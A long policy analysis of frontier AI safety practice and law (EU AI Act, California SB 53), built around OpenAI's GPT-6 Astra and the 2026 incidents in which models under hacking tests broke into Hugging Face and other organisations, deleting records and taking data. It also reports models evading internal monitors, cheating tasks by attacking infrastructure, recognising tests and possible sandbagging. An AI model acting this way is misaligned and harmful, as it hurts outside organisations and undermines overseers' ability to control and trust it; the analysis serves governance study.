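# Frontier AI safety: what governments could require and what firms can do voluntarily

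## How frontier developers manage risk and what regulation adds

Frontier AI safety is the work of finding out what the most capable general-purpose AI models can do and limiting the harm they could cause. The companies that train these frontier models, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety teams worry mainly about severe harm: a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into critical computer systems, or act against the wishes of the people running it, which researchers call misalignment.

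Companies began managing the risks of frontier AI voluntarily. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first plan for managing these risks in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then built on those plans.

### One model from training to monitoring

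GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published several accounts of the model's development while it was under way. Other developers differ in the details.

Training has two main phases. The model first learns from a large body of data, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. By this second phase the model can write and run code, so it can do damage before any customer has used it. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations. Safety and security teams therefore have to contain and monitor the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for any code the model writes,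 and a multi-stage monitoring system. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment, and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

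That summer OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened these controls. The public knows about the pause because the company announced it. As of August, OpenAI intended to bring outside organisations into this part of the work but had not yet done so.

Developers run evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, alongside training. OpenAI measures the results against its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this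 threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did well again, and in the process it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. After this further testing, OpenAI declared the threshold met.

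Outsiders help evaluate models at the developer's invitation. OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra. By September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already been evaluating the company's models for more than a year, and the UK's AI Security Institute had been attacking the models' safeguards to find weaknesses, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

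A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that lowers risk. Astra needed safeguards against both human misuse and the model itself. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, added automated filters, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for misalignment, the company gave both models very hard tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

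Those are good numbers, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and chose what to report. It was also candid about problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did, which makes that reasoning less useful as evidence, and that Astra can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers tell it to. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

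Employees start using a model, often as a coding assistant, well before customers do. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, gave access only to a restricted group, encrypted the saved copies and monitored every session in which the model could use tools. Staff had to pause any work that did not comply. Outsiders can see very little of this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but the summaries are confidential, according to *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

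OpenAI published the system card, a long report on tests and safeguards, on the day it released Astra. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defensive work to follow. After release, independent researchers can try the model themselves. Many legal duties also begin at release. SB 53 requires a public report before or at release, and EU law attaches many of its duties to "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU.

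Monitoring continues afterwards through a system like the internal one, which checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers let it use tools and can halt a task that looks unauthorised. Only OpenAI sees the overall pattern of these interruptions, although users notice them when they happen. In November 2026 OpenAI invited a few outside organisations in for a closer look. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models from a secure environment on site.

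### What a safety framework contains

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development because it had written down in advance what a Critical result would require. Such a document, called a safety framework, is a developer's published plan stating which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) is fairly typical.

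Google DeepMind's framework starts with a list of risks. Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. A further category covers misalignment and models that speed up AI research. For each risk, the framework defines one or more "Critical Capability Levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company did nothing about them. One level is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Version 3.1 added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe.

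The company tests a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, unless that release is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers. It also sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches a critical level, the company applies both security and deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. Deployment measures include refusal training, monitoring and checks on users. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for the proposed use. An internal body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

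For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires the deployment measures only for external release, so internal use and further development can go ahead without them. OpenAI's framework is stricter on this point because a Critical result triggers safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. Google DeepMind may also take account of rivals when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, since releasing a model adds less danger if a comparable public model already has weak protections. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but it lets the most careless developer lower the standard for everyone else.

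The company promises to review the framework at least once a year, and "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The framework's governance section is one paragraph long and names no committee or officer. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new version overall but calls that section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' frameworks and found that all 12 had provisions on accountability and updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

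### What makes a measure regulation

To work as regulation, a measure needs four parts: a duty, a trigger that determines who has the duty, an inspector, and a penalty. A restaurant may clean its kitchen every night by choice, but hygiene law requires anyone who serves food to the public to keep the kitchen clean, lets an inspector demand to see it, and imposes a fine for violations. Without a clear trigger, nobody knows who has the duty, and if there is no inspector, violations are punished only when they happen to be discovered.

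SB 53 states three of them plainly. Its trigger is training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation (The National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). The inspector is weaker, because the Office of Emergency Services mostly receives and reviews what developers and the public send it.

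The EU has a stronger power to obtain information. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Law can also turn a company's existing practice into an obligation without changing it much. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy SB 53 and the EU rules. It borrows heavily from the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI can now face a penalty if it departs from the new document. OpenAI says the new framework applies to models it has released and, for certain risks, to some internal uses. The Preparedness Framework still covers whatever OpenAI does beyond the legal minimum, and the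 company can rewrite that part as it likes. Developers commonly revise their frameworks, and Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

Arrangements for managing frontier AI risk range from private practice to state permits. OpenAI's monitoring of its training runs began as private practice. A published framework is a public promise, so outsiders can compare the company's conduct with it. A law can require developers to publish a framework but may let them decide what it contains. The California committee noted that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Inspection lets officials check a developer's conduct themselves. In an audit, an independent party uses non-public information to check the developer's claims against a stated standard. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed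 the requirement to address opponents' concerns. Under a permit system, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a model, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine.

### The main legal regimes

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and the AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply.

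California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first US state law to set broad safety and transparency rules for frontier developers. It mainly requires developers to publish information, but it also requires them to report serious incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns.

New York has its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. GovAI lists it with SB 53 and the EU AI Act as legislation built on companies' safety frameworks.

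The US federal government has relied on developers' cooperation. CAISI tests models that developers choose to submit, and the White House Accord of September 2026 added voluntary commitments.

### Where practice and law fail to meet

In Astra's case, safety work and the law are mismatched in three ways. One is timing. OpenAI halted training, tightened its test environments and restricted its own staff's access before the release, which triggers many of the legal duties. Whether the EU rules apply that early is disputed, because some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers testing, as Constantin reports. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

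Another difficulty is measurement. A legislature can order developers to keep risk low, but tests may not show whether they have. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such judgments were getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Alignment is even harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

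The last is verification. Nearly everything in this account of Astra comes from OpenAI. Companies have reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic, for example, redacts its public safety roadmap partly so that attackers learn less about its defences, but it gives the full text to its employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Still, outsiders can't tell from a published plan whether the developer followed it. They need access to check, and developers still mostly decide whether to grant it.

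## When the law applies: testing and internal use before release

The event that triggers a legal duty determines when the duty applies and to whom. For products, that event is usually sale, so a carmaker can crash prototypes on its own track for years before most product safety law applies. This works because a prototype failure there rarely hurts anyone outside the company, and workplace law protects its workers.

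Laws written for released products fit frontier models badly, because a model may reach other people's computers while its developer is still testing it. This happened several times in 2026, and regulators then had to work out whether those laws covered it.

### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how good the models were at hacking, and had weakened their safeguards to see their full ability. The models were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

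According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data along with credentials for the company's messaging system. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. In earlier notices, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had used four accounts on other online services without permission. The models also compromised OpenAI's own research systems, but the company reported no effect on its customers' data.

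Hugging Face's security team was the first to detect the intrusion, and stopped it. The company announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, staff there made the connection the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen a model reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how serious the problem was.

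The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that all three happened during tests involving an outside evaluation company, Irregular. Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the unauthorised access.

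The harm varied across the three cases. In one, a model got into a company's database and, Anthropic later reported, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, harmful code written by the model ran on 15 outside computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's online application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

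In August Anthropic found a fourth breach, dating from January, that its first search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

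Most of these facts are public because the two developers chose to publish them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell even the state about the Hugging Face breach. It also cautions that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

### The EU exemption for research and testing

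The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on "providers", here meaning companies that place such a model on the market by first making it available in the EU. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Zhang Ying's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026) concludes from these definitions that the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents all depend on the model being released.

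Article 2(8) of the Act explicitly exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market or into service.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. He thinks the law's drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as the company putting the agent into service.

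An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a good reason to want a law that covers escapes, but it is weak support for reading the Act that way. Under the Act, a company makes a model available by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply its models to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense of the word.

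The last sentence of Article 2(8) gives the Commission a slightly stronger argument, because it excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and the conditions were real once the models were attacking live systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation that a company runs to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose, and an accident does not fit that definition well either.

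A better argument starts from the Act's duty to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models. Article 55 applies this duty to systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the EU, and expressly includes risks from a model's development, as well as its release and use. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, describes this work as continuing throughout a model's life cycle, including development before release. A duty to manage the risks of development would have little effect if the regulator could never ask what happened during development.

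Scannell's side can reply that Article 55 binds only providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by releasing it. On one plausible reading, which is consistent with both provisions, a company has no obligations to the regulator while it tests a model, but once it releases the model it must be able to show that it managed the risks from the beginning. This reading would cover the early testing of any model the company later releases, but not a research model it never releases, however dangerous.

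In the Act, "put into service" includes a company's use of its own AI system in the EU, for example as a coding assistant for engineers in Dublin. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can therefore apply as soon as a company deploys a system internally, or uses the system's output in the EU, unless the company builds and uses the system solely for scientific research.

The Act's preamble gives this some support. It exempts many purely internal uses of a company's own models, but states that models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant obligations. A preamble guides interpretation but creates no duties, so the question remains open. The preamble also would not settle the 2026 cases, because those models were being tested rather than used for everyday work by staff.

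### Whether any of the models was already on the market

At least one of the OpenAI models that ran code on Hugging Face's servers had almost certainly been released before it did so. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a limited preview of that model on 26 June, and Notebookcheck reports that Sol became generally available on 9 July, with a worldwide rollout. According to OpenAI's timeline, its models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

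The evidence for the EU is indirect but fairly good. A worldwide rollout would normally include the EU, and the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, treats Sol as a model for which OpenAI has duties under the Act. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* criticizes OpenAI for publishing a training-data summary for a sister model but not for Sol.

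Article 2(8) exempts only activity before release, and OpenAI was still testing Sol after it had gone on sale. The company could argue that the version it was testing, which had weakened safeguards, was not the product it was selling. That argument is not very convincing, because developers themselves treat safeguards as something added to a model. Anthropic (2026), for instance, describes Claude Mythos 5 and the more widely available Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single model.

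Sol played the smaller part, however. OpenAI attributes the main attack to an internal research model of similar size, which it never intended to release and has since locked away. Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The AI Office therefore doesn't need the laboratory-escape theory to ask how OpenAI managed Sol's risks, but the worst damage came from a model that the Act may not cover.

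Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that the breach was reportable. If OpenAI had run the test with the research model alone, the Commission's case would be much weaker, even though Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same harm. A legal trigger that depends on such a detail is a poor guide to how dangerous an activity is.

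Anthropic's cases are harder for the Commission. They involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic says it regularly runs these tests before release. If each test came before that model's release, the exemption covered it at the time. But the first three models reached customers in some form, so under the life-cycle reading Anthropic might still have to explain how it managed their risks during testing.

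All four of Anthropic's known breaches, and OpenAI's, happened before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By then, the duties had applied to newly released models for a year.

### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office has started with requests for information. A request is not an accusation, but a company can be fined just for giving incorrect or misleading answers.

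Accounts differ on when the requests went out. According to Huxiu, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed on 29 August that the office had written to leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise on the Act, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that the three topics were evaluation by outsiders, monitoring of how people use the models, and whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

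Five days later, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's breaches. These may have been part of the first round or a follow-up to it. The panel's experts had meanwhile warned Virkkunen that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, it had not announced any proceedings or found that either company broke the law.

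Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument rests on the duty to manage risk over a model's life cycle, so the Commission would not have to claim that an escaped model has been placed on the market. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, and it has separate powers to restrict a model.

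### General law without an AI trigger

Some laws apply whether or not a company has released anything. Computer misuse law makes it a crime to break into someone else's systems, whether the tool used was a product or a prototype. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, it would likely have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

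Intent would be difficult to prove. That act punishes people who access a computer intentionally and without authorisation, and California's equivalent requires that they do so knowingly. A prosecutor cannot charge a model, because it is not a legal person, and would have to prove that a person or the company had the required intent or knowledge, perhaps by showing that managers knew models were getting out and carried on anyway. OpenAI's staff did intend to run a hacking test, but no public evidence suggests that they meant it to reach Hugging Face. The warning signs in May would be important evidence, but OpenAI's account describes people who failed to connect them, which is closer to carelessness than to intent.

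A court may soon consider some of these legal questions. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny.

Negligence fits the facts better because it does not require intent. Broadly, a claimant must show that the company owed it a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty, and harmed it as a result. The developers' own reports would help a claimant. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed test records more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI's report on the missed signals would be at least as useful to a claimant. How much a claimant could recover depends on what losses it can prove.

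General law also has a practical weakness, because enforcing it usually depends on a victim taking action. Hugging Face did not publicly pursue OpenAI. It worked with the company on the repairs, and OpenAI gave it access to a programme that supplies advanced cyber capabilities to defenders. This may well have been sensible for Hugging Face, but it produced no ruling on what care a developer owes to outsiders. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know about the breach until Anthropic told them, so they could not have sued before then.

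Public authorities can act without a victim's complaint. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Such an inquiry still comes after the harm. None of these general laws specifies in advance how a developer should seal a test environment or when it should stop a test.

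### Internal use under SB 53

California's SB 53 avoids part of the EU's difficulty because it applies to a company once it begins training a large enough model. Its duties apply at different stages, and the public report on a model is due by release, which the law calls deployment. Giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a test like the ones Anthropic ran with Irregular would not trigger that report.

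Large developers have two other duties concerning internal use. Their published safety frameworks must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state confidential summaries of any such assessments, by default every three months. The legal text, reproduced in the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), lets a developer use "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

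In principle, these summaries give a government regular information about models that the public has never seen. But they only have to cover catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach fell far below that threshold. A careful developer would still discuss it as evidence of what a more capable model might do, but the law does not require a list of past escapes. The state also receives only a summary of the developer's assessment, without the full assessment or the test records behind it.

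The law also doesn't require developers to get the state's approval before using a model internally. A developer on the default schedule could start using a new model the day after sending one summary, and the state might not hear about the risks until the next summary almost three months later. By comparison, OpenAI's models took about a day to go from finding usable Hugging Face credentials to running code on Hugging Face's servers.

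Other states may apply their laws earlier. Huxiu reports that an Illinois law on AI safety measures explicitly names development as an activity that brings a company under its rules. But Zhang observes that the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin at deployment, and that the laws cover training only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits. He expects legislators to eventually create a "quasi-provider" category for companies that owe safety duties while they train and test a model, whether or not they ever sell it.

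## Whether safety can be measured well enough to write into law

If legislators extended safety duties back into training and testing, regulators would still need a way to tell which developers have those duties and whether they have met them. A speed limit works because police can measure a car's speed in a second and courts accept the reading. Regulators of frontier AI could try to measure the computation that goes into a model, what the model can do, or how well its safeguards work. Computation is by far the easiest to measure, but it is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

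### Training computation

Developers can estimate training computation with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

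Take a model with 300 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This model is well over that threshold but below California's, which is 10^26. A model with a trillion parameters trained on the same data would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both.

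The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Developers may instead calculate the total from their hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. In one worked example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second. At 50% of that speed, the total is about 10^23 operations.

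A developer can calculate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, which is a big advantage of this measure. California's definition covers a company that intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

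If D covers only the initial training data, the simple formula omits reinforcement learning and other later training. The European Commission (2025) tells developers to add that computation, as well as any they use to generate private training data, including data they discard. They do not have to count the training of the "parent" model in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a large model, distil much of its ability into a smaller one with 5 × 10^24, and release only the smaller one. The released model would be below the EU threshold, and the main EU duties might not apply to the parent because the company never put it on the market.

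The formula also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that none of the major threshold rules counts this computation. As an illustration, he describes an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in one design but only 10^24 in another that does more work at run time. He still considers training computation a useful first screen.

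A model below the EU's training-compute threshold is not necessarily harmless. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10^24 operations, as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore creates a presumption that can be challenged, which is a sensible use of such a rough measure.

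Regulators also have trouble checking the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the EU and US threshold rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model that used slightly more than 10^25. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. In a list that ends in mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI identified 33 models that it believed were above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. When it inferred computation from test scores, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. In November 2026 an open letter urged the EU to build the capacity to verify both computation and test results (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

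Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though its low and high scenarios for 2027 were 10 and 80. The European Commission must adjust the EU threshold when technology requires it. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so, despite requests from experts and EU governments. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

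*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what someone can measure. The amount of computation developers use is a reasonable way to decide which of them must answer a regulator's questions, but it isn't enough to determine whether their models are safe.

### What a capability test can prove

A capability threshold seems like a better trigger because it depends on what a model can do. For example, a law could impose extra duties once a model can break into well-defended systems without human help, which is close to OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. The regulator would then have to decide what counts as proof that a model can do this.

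A model that succeeds at a task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may have the ability too, if the tester gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) explains that a developer's result is a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone with better tools or more computing power may get more out of the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR showing that, on certain tasks, the choice of elicitation method mattered much more than the choice of model version.

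McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured part of this effect at the UK's AI Security Institute. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, letting them submit answers repeatedly and giving them far more tokens than testers usually do. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to scores on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose by a similar amount when the budget went from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. The gains varied widely between models, and the extra tokens made almost no difference on a medical benchmark and one of the two software benchmarks.

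The hacking results matter most for regulation. On 71 challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the researchers didn't find out how good the models could get, even with a limit much higher than normal. The models could tell whether each attempt had succeeded, but a real attacker usually can too.

A law based on test scores would therefore have to specify the budget, the tools and the number of attempts. Otherwise a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could run a short test and truthfully report a low score. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally make better use of large budgets, so a budget that is adequate this year may be too small to show what next year's models can do.

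Scores can also be too high. A model may have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI suspected with Astra, or may find a way to cheat. A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model really did the task.

A strong result is thus good legal evidence for imposing a duty on a developer, but a weak result is poor evidence for exempting one. OpenAI dealt with this by acting when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A legislature could adopt the same trigger, but it would cover many models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that testers cannot yet show that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability or tendency. It gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this flaw only after the system's release.

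### Models that recognise a test

Tests of how a model tends to behave can also mislead, because the model may notice that it is being tested and act differently. Similarly, police learn little about how someone normally drives if the driver sees their car and slows down.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which records came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real-use record. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did best in its family.

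Li and colleagues build on a study by Needham and colleagues (2025), which measured test recognition using 1,000 records from 61 sources. The best of nine frontier models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on sessions in which the model acted as an agent. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues changed both the records and the questions. They also found that the choice of questions could change a model's score by up to 0.08.

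Both studies asked the models directly, so neither shows that a model considers whether it is being tested without being prompted, or that doing so changes its behaviour. Research on the effect on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of the experiments. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed statements about being tested in a model's written reasoning, and this changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) did something similar with open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' awareness of testing, which shifted safety-related behaviour in different directions for different models.

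These results may reflect differences between models and tasks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links between a model's ability to detect a test and its tendency to act differently in one, although it examined behaviour in depth in just one model. High AUROC scores for detecting tests are therefore a reason to distrust a good test result, but they don't show that the result is false.

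In one real incident, an Anthropic model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. It seems to have behaved worse while it believed it was in an exercise, which is the opposite of the usual worry. A regulator therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that every model behaves better when it believes it is being tested.

Evaluators already treat models' ability to recognise tests as a serious limitation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. If a law had required a pass or fail result, that evaluator could not have given one honestly.

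Capability tests are less vulnerable to faking, since a model can't demonstrate a skill it lacks, but it could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can look for signs of sandbagging inside the model or in its written reasoning, but an outside evaluator needs their permission to do the same.

### Whether safeguards are good enough

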